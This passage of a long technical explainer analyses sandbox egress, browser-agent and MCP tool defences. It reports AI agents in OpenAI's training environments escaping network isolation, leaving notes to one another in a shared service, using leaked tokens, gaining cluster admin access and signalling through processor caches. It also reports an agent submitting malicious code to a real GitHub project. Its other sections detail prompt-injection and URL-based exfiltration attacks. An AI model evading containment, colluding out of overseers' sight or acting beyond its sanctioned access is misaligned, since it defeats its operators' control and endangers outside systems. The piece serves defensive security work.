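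For capable agents with time to search, the higher value may be closer to the truth. After the incident, OpenAI kept a few connections from its training environments for metrics, logging and authentication, and set its own agents to attack them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services, and that these vulnerabilities gave them limited internet access. A person reviewing an allowlist would probably approve such services without much thought.

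Removing arrows helps for any value of q. In the example, a separate program could download approved packages from the internet and copy them into the package service, which would then need no internet connection. The workload could still reach the control panel through the login service, though, and an attacker there could create a new connection to the internet. Also removing the arrow from the login service to the control panel would leave four reachable systems, none of which leads to the internet. However, each package would be unavailable until somebody imported it.

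Even a complete list of a service's outgoing connections doesn't cover all the risk, because a compromised service can also affect the systems that download from it. In July, one workload replaced a trusted item in Artifactory's storage with its own version, which another machine might have run, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. A full review would therefore cover both what the package service can reach and which systems trust what it supplies.

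### The shared credential

Installing a package requires only read access, but the shared Artifactory credential also let agents write files. Agents left notes for one another in the service, and others found them and replied. OpenAI says they did this without exploiting a vulnerability. The credential gave workloads that were supposed to be isolated a place where all of them could read and write.

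A shared writable service connects every pair of workloads that use it. With 100 workloads, that makes 4,950 connections, none of which appears on any workload's allowlist. An agent that found a flaw could pass the method to the others, so each workload's chance of a way out depended on the most successful agent in the group.

The message board also weakened the rules that varied by workload, because the strictest workload could in effect be only as isolated as the least strict one that shared the service. The agent that left the first note did so in case an agent in a different environment had the file. If an agent with web access had supplied it, a workload with no internet access would have received material from the internet without breaking its own network rules.

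Some of those rules were so loose that WebCache, a service meant for reading web content, also passed on uploads. On 26 May, agents used it to upload files to Hugging Face and set up a relay there, with access tokens that other people had accidentally published. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected with the July intrusion.

Separate credentials for each workload, limited to reading packages, would have prevented the original message board. They would also have let OpenAI see in the logs which workload had done what, and cut off one workload without stopping the rest. But the service would also have had to refuse requests with no credential, because after OpenAI withdrew the shared credential, agents built a second message board with requests that needed no login.

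### OpenAI's new network design

On 20 July, OpenAI began by denying research workloads all outbound network access. It blocked their access to Artifactory and later removed the service from that environment. It cut back traffic to WebCache, deleted private links to it and required every workload to run inside a small virtual machine.

The design that followed permits outbound connections only to approved destinations. It bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through other systems, except through a service that supplies cached web content for specific tasks. Other workloads can also use that service, and OpenAI decides case by case whether to let them fetch live pages.

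High-risk workloads now have two layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the infrastructure of the cluster, the group of machines that run the sandboxes. If each layer had a 5% chance of failing and the failures were independent, both would fail 0.25% of the time. That figure would not hold if one administrator account could switch off both layers, because an attacker would then need only that account.

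On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and used credentials found there to create load balancers, which direct incoming traffic to servers. This potentially exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI has since added controls meant to prevent workloads, and any service they compromise, from changing their own network boundary or opening new outbound paths.

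A second layer would not have stopped the original escape. Artifactory was a permitted destination, so two independent firewalls with the same allowlist would both have let the agents reach it. Changing the supporting services does address the cause. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing them so that they can't provide a less protected route. The layers matter in case an agent breaks the sandbox or a firewall has a flaw.

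### What the researchers lost

Researchers immediately lost package installation through Artifactory and much of the web access that some research jobs had relied on. ExploitGym stopped altogether, and other cyber evaluations, even lower-risk ones, needed clearance before they could resume. OpenAI's first disclosure acknowledged that strict infrastructure controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

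OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company used the time to strengthen and attack its own research environments and expand monitoring. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI has not published the cost. Network rules do not explain all of the delay, because the company was also looking for evidence that its models were better aligned.

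The new controls soon failed. On 20 September, another model in training reached the internet through a configuration mistake, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). It sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that a reviewer acknowledged an alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and nobody stopped it by hand for more than two hours. OpenAI again paused training that involved tools on its most capable models.

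When training restarted on 1 October, the most advanced models had no live internet access. They work with a large store of indexed and cached web pages, which Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes as an "offline world". OpenAI says training and most evaluation do not need the live internet. If so, some of the access it removed had been convenient but not necessary, although building the replacement took considerable work.

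For months, people had been telling OpenAI to disconnect its models from the internet. InfoCom cites a security engineer at the company who explained in September that this was hard because training draws on many resources and tools, and thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that separating AI data centres from the internet would in practice mean moving research teams into them, and doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company acting alone. OpenAI chose a less burdensome option, taking the models' environments offline and leaving its researchers connected.

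An offline environment can still have connections that no network diagram shows. OpenAI's red-team agents escaped from some of the virtual machines and found a way to pass messages to one another through a processor's cache, the fast memory that programs on the same chip share. OpenAI says it has fixed the virtual machine flaws it found and now monitors for models trying to collaborate.

### A test with the internet switched on

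In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber test with the opposite network setting. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave agents open internet access, partly so that they could download the tools they needed. Nothing escaped from the sandbox, but in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. A human maintainer rejected it, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

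OpenAI's agents had to find flaws in a permitted service before they could reach an outside system, while AISI's agents could connect to one directly. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber tests. It will also require staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Allowing access only to a list of download sites might not have prevented the submission, because GitHub would be an obvious site to include and also accepts uploads.

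A configuration error can also let models reach the internet during a test meant to be offline. OpenAI reports that this happened in hacking exercises run by Irregular, a company that tests its models. A connection test like those suggested earlier for sandboxes would probably have exposed the error.

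## Browser agents, which cannot list their destinations in advance

OpenAI could take its training environments offline, but people use browser agents on live websites. A browser agent opens pages, clicks and types for its user, who often doesn't say which sites to visit. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, which describes how the company tests its browser agent, gives the example of a user asking to download a podcast episode from their YouTube account. The request contains no web address, so the model has to infer one.

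A fixed list of allowed domains works badly for browser agents. By the earlier estimate, even a list of the million most popular sites would let only 36% of 20-page tasks finish without a refusal, and it would include many sites where an attacker could collect data. A shorter list can include such sites too. Google's coding tool Antigravity limited its browser to a default list of domains, but Willison notes in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that the list included a service that lets anyone record incoming requests.

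Mistakes also do more damage in a browser, because the user is usually logged in to several sites. The browser's same-origin policy stops a page from one origin from reading pages from another. An origin is a combination of protocol, host name and port, such as `https://shop.example`. An agent can bypass this separation by reading a page on one site and typing what it found into another. University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* demonstrates data theft by this route in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also meet the preconditions for this theft, provided a prompt injection succeeds.

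### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, a Google design that builds the allowlist during the task. Google launched Chrome's agent, auto browse, seven weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026).

In this design, Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each session, one read-only and one read-writable. The agent can read pages from both sets but can click and type only on origins in the read-writable set, so information can go only to those origins. If a page embeds a frame from an origin in neither set, such as an advertisement, Chrome does not show that frame to the model.

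A Gemini model called the planner reads the pages and proposes each step. When it proposes a site outside the readable set, a separate model checks whether the site is relevant to the user's task. Chrome adds the site's origin to the set and opens the page only if that model agrees. The same model also checks any attempt by a page to send the agent to a new origin. When the planner has written the address itself, Chrome also applies a fixed rule that the address must be known and public, because an invented address could carry private data.

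The relevance check is a variant of what Google calls the User Alignment Critic, a model that can veto any action that doesn't serve the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the proposed action but no unfiltered web content. The planner has to read web pages, so any page might hijack it. If the critic read the same pages, one injection could hijack both models, and the check would add little.

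Parker writes that the critic cannot be poisoned "directly" from the web, but an attacker can still influence it indirectly, because a hijacked planner chooses what to propose and the attacker can register a domain name that sounds relevant to the task. The critic probably also refuses some proposals wrongly, because it can't see a page that gives a good reason to visit an unfamiliar site.

### A shopping task

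Suppose a user asks the agent to check the manufacturer's size guide at `brand.example`, then add a blue T-shirt under $25 to the cart at `shop.example`. The shop goes into the read-writable set, and the size guide goes into the read-only set because the agent does not need to type anything there.

The shop's product page contains an advertisement from a third origin. Chrome leaves it out of what the planner sees, so instructions hidden in the advertisement have no effect. But the planner does see customer reviews, because they come from the shop's own origin. If a review tells the agent to open the user's webmail, the planner may propose doing so. The critic should reject the proposal, because buying a T-shirt doesn't require reading email. The planner then receives feedback and tries another plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

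An attacker would do better to write a review that recommends a coupon site. Google's *The new era of browsing* advertises that auto browse can apply discount codes and stay within a budget, so the critic could reasonably approve such a site. If the site were added to the read-writable set, the agent could type into it anything it had read during the task, perhaps including the user's name and delivery address. Even after the critic's mistake, the origin sets would limit the leak, because the agent never gained access to the webmail and so could not send the user's email.

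At the payment page, the agent should stop and ask the user to complete the purchase, as it does in Google's T-shirt example. Chrome also requires confirmation before the agent signs in with a saved password or opens a banking or medical site on a fixed list.

### What the published code enforces

The first release was simpler than the design. Parker says it tracked only the read-writable set, so the agent in the example could probably have typed on the size guide's site as well.

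Chrome's open-source code lets the browser move to another page within the same origin (Chromium, 2025). For any other move, the browser checks a fixed blocklist and a fixed allowlist, and the blocklist takes priority. A destination on neither list needs a further check.

The confirmation of new origins may do less than the design suggests, because a version of Chromium's settings from June 2026 or earlier leaves it off, while turning on the navigation gate and the prompts for sensitive sites. According to Chromium's comments, when the confirmation is on, the browser can ask a server or the user. In a "dark launch" mode, the browser asks the server but only logs the response, so that Google can see what the rule would have blocked before enforcing it.

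With these settings, a page could apparently send the agent to any site that no list covers, so the default is to allow. But Google can override the settings for groups of users, and its servers may check the planner's proposals before they reach the browser. Cyber Security 360's *Con l’architettura agentica di Chrome Enterprise il browser è un'altra cosa* reports that in August 2026 Google still presented limiting the agent to relevant origins as one of three pillars of its design for businesses. A company that relies on this limit could test it with a harmless page that redirects the agent to an unrelated site.

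### OpenAI's rule for links

OpenAI's rule for links, introduced above as a possible defence against EchoLeak, lets ChatGPT load an address automatically only if OpenAI's independent crawler has already found that exact address on the public web. The rule does not depend on the user's task.

Suppose the crawler has found `blog.example/shirts`. ChatGPT can load that page without asking the user. If an injected instruction makes the model add the user's email address to the end of the URL, the crawler has almost certainly never found the resulting URL. A list of permitted domains would treat the two URLs alike, because both belong to `blog.example`.

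In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on this kind of leak by hiding instructions in the titles and snippets it sees when it previews a link. Over 480 runs, the probability that the agent sent private data out was about 0.89. The agent used a small open model, so current products would probably resist more often. Users can't be expected to notice the leak themselves, because the agent's final answer can look harmless even when it has sent data out.

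For an unrecognised address, ChatGPT may warn the user that the link is unverified and could share information from the conversation, but the user can still open it. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes the same mechanism for page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, and for searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for longer investigations.

The rule protects only against private data leaking through the URLs the agent fetches. It does not cover what the agent types into a form on a known page. A known page can also contain a false size chart, a link to a fraudulent shop or an injected instruction, and its owner may have changed it since the crawler visited.

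An agent's choice among N known pages can leak up to log₂ N bits, so a visit to one of 1,000 pages can leak about 10 bits, or roughly three decimal digits. An attacker would need many visits to extract a whole document, but far fewer for a short password or a yes-or-no fact. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests caching each page for a few minutes or refusing repeat visits to the same address within a session. Either would make a long message harder to send.

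According to the same article, Rehberger reported the underlying flaw in early 2023, and OpenAI added a first check that December but did not apply it everywhere in the macOS and iOS apps. Rehberger also found ways around the check until OpenAI added stronger ones around August 2025. The rule needs complete mediation like any other, and developers can forget to apply it each time they add a feature that loads images or links.

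### Why the index has to be independent

Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages has a similar rule with a different definition of "known". Claude can fetch an exact address only if the user typed it or a search returned it. Until July 2026, it could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Willison describes how the researcher Ayush Paul used this exception. Through a series of links on his site, Paul persuaded Claude to spell out facts about the user by choosing which links to follow, and obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

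Claude never invented an address, so the rule worked as written. But Paul wrote the page that supplied the addresses and could generate as many as the attack needed. Anthropic fixed the flaw by blocking the tool from following links on fetched pages, which also prevents Claude from following useful links in documentation.

To get around OpenAI's rule, an attacker has to publish the addresses first and wait for the crawler to find them. This takes extra work but is possible, particularly for someone who already runs a large website. The index is built independently of the user's conversation, which keeps private data out of it, but attackers can still get addresses into it by publishing them.

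### Cached search

Cached search goes further by not contacting the website. The agent searches an index and reads saved copies of pages, so the site's owner learns nothing from the agent's choice of page. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes browsing in which no live requests leave the company's controlled network.

The main drawback is missing and outdated pages. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* says the index may lack pages that are new, rarely visited, behind a login or closed to crawlers. OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh a given page by a certain time, and results may not show when OpenAI saved the copy. In the T-shirt task, the agent could find the size guide but might quote last month's price, and it could not fill the cart.

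Saved pages can also contain injected instructions. OpenAI acknowledges in *Lockdown Mode* that these can still make an answer wrong, although the mode limits the routes by which data could leave. It combines cached browsing with other restrictions, including turning off agent mode and Deep Research. OpenAI first aimed it at a small group of users with high security needs. By June 2026 it was available on free and paid personal plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. Users can turn it off for a single chat. It does not affect Codex's network access, and administrators of an organisation's workspace must restrict connected apps separately.

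Providers differ on whether web search uses live access by default. AWS's *Web Search* says Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, uses its own index and cache unless a customer grants a separate permission for live access. OpenAI's *Web search* says live search is the default for developers who build agents on its platform, while Codex normally starts with cached search.

In June 2026, Codex gained a mode between the two. *Indexed Web Search* (2026) explains that searches run live, but the agent can open a page only if OpenAI's server approves the address. Users can further restrict the agent to a list of domains, but they cannot add addresses to the server's list. Live searches give the agent fresher results than cached search, but the snippets can still contain injected instructions, as they did in Lan and colleagues' experiment.

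### How the three approaches differ

| | Chrome's origin sets | OpenAI's link rule | Cached search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as known | A site relevant to the current task | An exact address already found on the public web | A page with a saved copy |
| Who decides | A model that doesn't see page text, along with fixed lists | A lookup in an independent index | A lookup in the provider's index or cache |
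| What the user sees on refusal | Often only a change of plan; a request for confirmation at sensitive sites | A different source or a warning about the link | A message that the page is unavailable, or an answer without it |

The relevance check and the link rule protect against different attacks. The front page of a webmail service is public, so the link rule would let a hijacked shopping agent open it, but the relevance check should block it. A coupon site may pass the relevance check, but the link rule would still stop the agent from loading an address on that site that contains the user's details. Chrome combines the two by requiring addresses written by the model to be public as well as relevant.

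A lookup is also more predictable than a model's judgement, and an attacker can't change its result with persuasive text. But only the relevance check can permit a site for one task and block it for another.

A refusal can be hard to notice under any of these approaches. If a page is missing from Bedrock's cache, the model may tell the user, or it may answer from the information it has. In the second case, the user doesn't know a source is missing and has no reason to supply it.

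### Attacks on five browser agents

In August 2026, the security company Zenity presented attacks on browser agents from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports more than 20 security issues. In one test, the researchers asked OpenAI's Atlas to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden instructions on the sign-up page made Atlas open the user's logged-in WhatsApp account and message every contact. A rule that allows known addresses would not stop this attack, because WhatsApp's web address is public. Checking whether each site is relevant to the task should stop it, because signing up for a newsletter doesn't require WhatsApp.

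In another test, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant to do it, and the assistant placed the order. Amazon was a legitimate site for the task, so limiting destinations could not have prevented the purchase.

SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* says that only Chrome performed well. The researchers had trouble getting Gemini to open a malicious address and succeeded only by giving it the address in pieces. Chrome's rule about public addresses should cover an address that the model assembles, so either the address was already public or the rule failed to catch it. The ranking is uncertain, however, because Gulf News reports that the researchers considered Atlas the best protected. OpenAI had announced a few weeks before the presentation that it was retiring Atlas. It says the protections it developed there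 now extend to its other browsing features.

Zenity also made Gemini delete servers in an Amazon Web Services account. If the user's task had nothing to do with that account, the relevance check failed. If the task did involve the account, the site belonged in the read-writable set, and only a check on the deletion could have prevented the damage. Google fixed every flaw Zenity reported. For some flaws, the other companies said they could not reproduce them, already knew of them or did not think they were worth fixing.

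## Tools and access scopes in the Model Context Protocol

When an agent acts through tools instead of web pages, each action has a name and arguments, so a designer can check more than a destination. Many agents get their tools through MCP. The version current in December 2026 dates from 28 July, and the Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next one.

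### From discovery to call

The MCP client is the part of an agent's harness that communicates with tool servers. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a list of the tools it offers. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments the tool accepts. The client normally puts these entries into the model's prompt. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the name and arguments. The server runs the tool, and the client passes the result to the model.

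The July version of the protocol removed the opening handshake and the session. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, each request is now independent and includes the protocol version and client identity. An approval given when the agent first connects therefore has no session to apply to, and a client that wants to control tools has to check every tool list and every call.

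When a server adds a tool, it should notify subscribed clients, but the notice contains no details, so the client has to fetch the tool list again. The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls, but it does not require anyone to approve a new tool before the model sees it, so MCP allows new tools by default unless the client adds an allowlist.

An allowlist based on tool names alone has gaps too. A server can change a tool's description or arguments without changing its name. Names are also unique only within a server, so if two servers each offer a tool called `search`, one entry would permit both. The specification suggests adding a server identifier to each name. It warns against using the name a server reports for itself, because two servers can report the same one.

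### What a client should assume about a tool

A tool entry can include annotations, which are hints about the tool's effects. If they are missing, the client should assume that the tool changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside systems. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) calls these defaults "deliberately cautious" in a March post. A cautious client would ask the user before calling such a tool and treat its output as untrusted.

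Strict defaults apply when a server omits annotations, but a server can avoid them by supplying false ones. For example, it can label a tool read-only when the tool deletes the user's files. Clients must therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use an annotation it could not trust. The project left each client to decide how much weight to give the annotations.

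One workable rule is for clients to believe an untrusted hint only when it makes them stricter, since a server gains little by falsely calling a harmless tool destructive. Many servers provide no annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. Most clients also trust any installed server, including a dishonest one.

A tool's description carries a further risk because the model reads it. In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in the description, and these can influence the model even if it never calls the tool. This attack may be rare in its obvious form. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and found no cases. But the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of 13,051 repositories, and it looked for known patterns, which a careful attacker would avoid.

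### How a client gets and extends its scopes

Authorisation is optional in MCP. Servers that run on the user's machine and communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from the environment, so the scope rules don't cover them.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client gets access to a server over the web. The client's first request has no token, so the server rejects it with a 401 error, which should name the scopes the client needs. The client requests those scopes and opens a browser page where the user consents. It then receives a token issued only for that MCP server.

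If the rejection specifies no scopes, the client requests every scope that the server lists as supported. That list should contain only the minimum scopes needed for basic functions, but the server's developer writes it, and if it includes every scope, the client will request them all.

When a token lacks a scope, the server should refuse the request with the code 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and the scopes the operation needs. A client acting for a user should then normally attempt a "step-up" by asking for a new token. It requests the scopes it has requested before along with the ones the server has just named, because otherwise it could lose one permission when it gains another. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, presents step-up as support for long tasks that turn out to need more privileges.

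The drawback is that scopes accumulate, because the step-up procedure never has the client give one back. The client also combines the scopes it requested, whether or not the user granted them. Read literally, the procedure allows a scope the user declined to reappear on the next consent page.

### An agent with read access is asked to send

Suppose an agent has a mail server token with the scope `mail:read`, and the user asks it to summarise a supplier's messages and send the summary to a colleague. The scope name is invented but follows the pattern of the specification's `files:read` and `files:write`.

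1. The client requests the tool list and receives `search_mail`, `read_mail` and `send_mail`.
2. The agent reads the supplier's messages and asks to call `send_mail`.
3. The client forwards the call with its token. The server finds no `mail:send` scope and refuses, naming the scope it needs.
4. The client requests a token with both scopes, and the browser shows a consent page.
5. The user agrees, the client repeats the call, and the server sends the message.

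The agent can now read private mail, including messages from strangers, and send messages to anyone. Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". If the supplier's next email contains an injected instruction to forward the user's other messages and the agent follows it, the server will allow it because the token already has the required scope.

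An injected instruction could also have started the sequence. The server would have sent the same refusal and the client would have opened the same consent page. That page presumably shows the scope but not the recipient or the text, so the user would have had little chance of spotting the attack.

A default-deny client would check the requested scope against a list of permitted scopes before opening the consent page. The specification allows this because a client may handle the error in other appropriate ways. If `mail:send` is not on the list, the agent could show the user a draft to send by hand. The list also protects against a server that requests too much access. If the server required `mail:full` to send one message, the client could only accept or reject that scope, because it must treat the named scopes as what the operation requires.

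If the user grants `mail:send`, the client could discard the wider token after sending the message and return to the read-only one. The user would then see a consent page each time the agent needed to send something. Neither token limits who receives the message, so restricting recipients requires a rule about the tool's arguments.

The server could also avoid the problem at the first step by returning only the tools that the token's scopes permit, which the specification allows. The agent would then never see `send_mail`, so it would probably never trigger the refusal that tells the client which scope to request, and the user would have to extend the agent's access some other way.

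Adding scopes later can be inconvenient. A bug report on Cursor's forum, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), describes a client that could not add a scope during a session, so the user had to log out and go through consent again. This fails closed, but a user who has done it a few times may well grant every scope at the start.

### An allowlist in the prompt or in a proxy

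A simpler approach is to list the permitted tools in the prompt and rely on the model to use no others. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares this with a proxy between the agent and its tools.

The experiment used 507 tools based on real services such as Stripe and GitHub, with each tool labelled by domain, such as payments or analytics. In each of 200 tasks, an agent permitted to work in one domain received a request that called for a tool from another. In one task, somebody claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

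Each model tried the tasks under three conditions: with the tools of both domains and no guidance, with the same tools and a prompt that named the permitted ones and forbade all others, and with only the tools that the proxy let through. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose an unauthorised tool.

| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
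| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

False claims of authority worked especially well on Haiku, which chose an unauthorised tool in 96% of those tasks when it had no guidance and in 22% when its prompt included the allowlist.

The zeros would be the same for any model, since a model that has to choose from a list of permitted tools cannot choose a forbidden one. The other rates probably overstate the problem, because the test forced the models to call a tool even when they should have declined. Uppala also ran a test in which the models could decline, which included 100 requests that the permitted tools could not fulfil. With the allowlist in its prompt, Haiku called no tool for 99% of these requests, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama.

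All three are small models, and larger ones may follow a written allowlist more reliably. A team that relied on the prompt would have to measure this again for every model it adopted, while the proxy applies the same rule whichever model is connected.

The proxy added little delay compared with the half second or more that a model usually takes to respond. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to process a request for the tool list, and 99% of requests took no more than 4.4 milliseconds. The paper's claim of "less than 2ms" is true of a typical request but not of the slowest. Uppala measured this on a single machine, and a real network would add more delay.

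The proxy had mixed effects on ordinary work. On 140 requests that the agents were permitted to fulfil, replacing the prompt's allowlist with the proxy raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. Haiku's stayed just under 20%. The proxy did not deny any authorised call, and Uppala attributes the differences to changes in which tools the models could see. That does not explain why a shorter list lowered Qwen's success rate.

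Uppala states several limits. The study tested only one prompt wording, and a better one might lower the rates. The proxy relies on a trustworthy issuer of agent identities and an uncompromised tool registry, so it does not protect against a malicious description in a permitted tool. It also does not cover an agent that hands work to another agent with broader permissions.

### Why the proxy both hides and refuses

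The proxy removes unauthorised tools from the list, then checks the tool's name again when the agent makes a call. The second check is needed because hiding a tool only changes what the model reads. A call is a separate request, and the model can put any name in it. It could guess the name `send_mail` or read it in an injected email. The list can also be out of date, because clients may cache it. The specification's example allows caching for five minutes, and an administrator might withdraw a permission in that time.

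Refusing calls without hiding any tools would block the same unauthorised calls, but each refusal would waste a step and might prompt the model to look for a way around it. Refusals could be frequent, since models without guidance chose a forbidden tool in roughly half to two-thirds of Uppala's tasks. The forbidden tools' descriptions would also stay in the prompt, where a poisoned one could affect how the model uses its permitted tools. Hiding tools also takes less space than a written allowlist, which for 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens to every request, by Uppala's estimate.

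The experiment tested only the effect of hiding tools. The models chose from the filtered list, and nothing prompted them to name a tool outside it, so the only support for the second check is the argument above.

### ToolGuardian: vetting tools before admission

Before a proxy can enforce an allowlist, someone has to decide which tools belong on it. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested how much evidence this decision needs. Their system collects up to four kinds:

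- the tool's own description and documentation
- a record of the system calls it makes when it runs
- its effects in a test environment with imitation outside services
- an analysis of its source code

The system turns this evidence into facts, such as "can start other programs" or "contacts the network without declaring it". It then applies logical rules to reject the tool or admit it with restrictions, with a warning or freely.

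The test set had 16 tools. Eight were benign, and eight were malicious variants of real open-source tools that kept the original functions and descriptions. One variant converted PDF files as advertised but also sent their contents to an outside server.

| Evidence used | Malicious tools rejected | Benign tools rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 50% |
| Plus system calls | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 81% |
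| Plus observed effects | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 88% |
| Plus source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 81% |

When the rules used only the tools' descriptions, they did no better than chance. This was partly because the test gave malicious tools honest-looking descriptions, but a real attacker would do the same.

The best result, an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false rejections) of 0.86, also overstates how useful the system would be in practice. At that level of evidence, the system admitted all eight benign tools only with restrictions. It didn't freely admit the two malicious tools it failed to reject either, so an administrator would have had ten tools to treat with caution and little help in finding the two malicious ones. The system didn't freely admit any benign tool at any level of evidence.

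With access to source code, the rules caught one more malicious tool but also rejected two useful ones. One of the useful tools was a terminal controller that could run programs and capture the screen. These powers are reasonable for an administrative tool, but an attacker would want them too.

Ravindran and Deochake also gave the same facts to a simple scoring program and to a language model. With evidence of observed effects, both matched the logical rules exactly, so the evidence mattered more than the method of judging it. The language model used about 2,700 tokens per tool when it had all four kinds of evidence. The logical rules took almost no computation to run, but people had to write and test them, along with exceptions for legitimate tools.

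Sixteen tools are too few to give reliable error rates, and a test run can miss behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Vetting also doesn't establish whether two acceptable tools are safe together. In one of the study's examples, a database reader and a GitHub client both passed vetting, but using them in sequence could publish private records. Most of the evidence requires a copy of the tool, so a customer cannot record system calls or read source code on a remote server that someone else runs.

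### When a tool changes after approval

Vetting covers a tool only as it was when reviewed. Anthropic points out that a user can read a local tool's code and pin its version, whereas a remote tool can change at any time after approval. Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a "rug pull". *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems published in March 2026, reports that clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

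Harmless changes are common, which makes malicious ones harder to notice. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that by the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in its initial set and withdrawn another 22.1%. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public registry and found that 40.6% had changed "silently", with the same identifiers but a different meaning or destination. For most of these servers, only the wording of a description had changed. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2% of the total) had moved to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so it can't show when a tool has changed.

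One remedy is to pin the tool's definition. When someone approves a tool, the client stores a hash of its name, description, argument schema and annotations. The client recomputes the hash whenever it receives the tool list and blocks the tool if the hash has changed. It also blocks new tools, since they have no stored hash. Kraishan recommends pinning the server's host in the same way and asking the user to consent again if the host changes.

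A client that pins tool descriptions has to have them reviewed again when they change. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked the registry for 89 days and measured about two description changes a day for every 1,000 servers. At that rate, a company using 50 servers would review one about every ten days. If it pinned the whole registry entry, including version numbers, it would have about five reviews a week. The real workload could be quite different, because a client would pin live tool lists, and these figures cover only registry entries, whose descriptions have at most 100 characters.

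Rechecking only the 5% of servers with the most past changes would save work, but Bharti found that it would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends running a new check whenever a hash changes and periodically reviewing the whole catalogue. The hashing must also be consistent, because a version that failed to strip spaces as the original program did raised 34 false alarms among 781 entries.

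Pinning a tool's definition does not stop the code behind it from changing. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks, keeping the version numbers fixed. Seven tools began to give different responses. Three of them changed after a reinstall of the same versions, perhaps because packages they depended on had changed.

The proposed remedy is to record a tool's responses to a set of test inputs at approval, then later resend some of those inputs and compare the responses. In a trial with an agent, this reduced the number of tasks affected by substituted tools from 15 to 9 out of 16. Two substituted tools always passed because none of the recorded inputs triggered the difference. The method also adds calls each time the client verifies a tool, and it suits some tools poorly, since testing `send_mail` this way would mean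 sending mail.

Comparing responses also can't detect a tool that does its normal job and something else. The fake email package that copied outgoing messages to an attacker could have passed this check, because each message still went out and the agent could have received the usual confirmation.

Anthropic continuously reviews the remote tools in its own directory and advises users to treat all others as untrusted and test them on fake data first. Testing would expose a tool that is already malicious, but not one that turns malicious later. Narrow scopes can limit the damage from such a tool, but only if the user applies them to the right credentials. The scope on the agent's token limits what the agent can ask an MCP mail server to do. If a third party runs that server, it accesses the user's mailbox with separate credentials, and a malicious update could do anything those credentials allow.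 The user would have to restrict the server's access at the mail service itself.

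## Permissions written for each task: Progent, ToolFence and Strands Box

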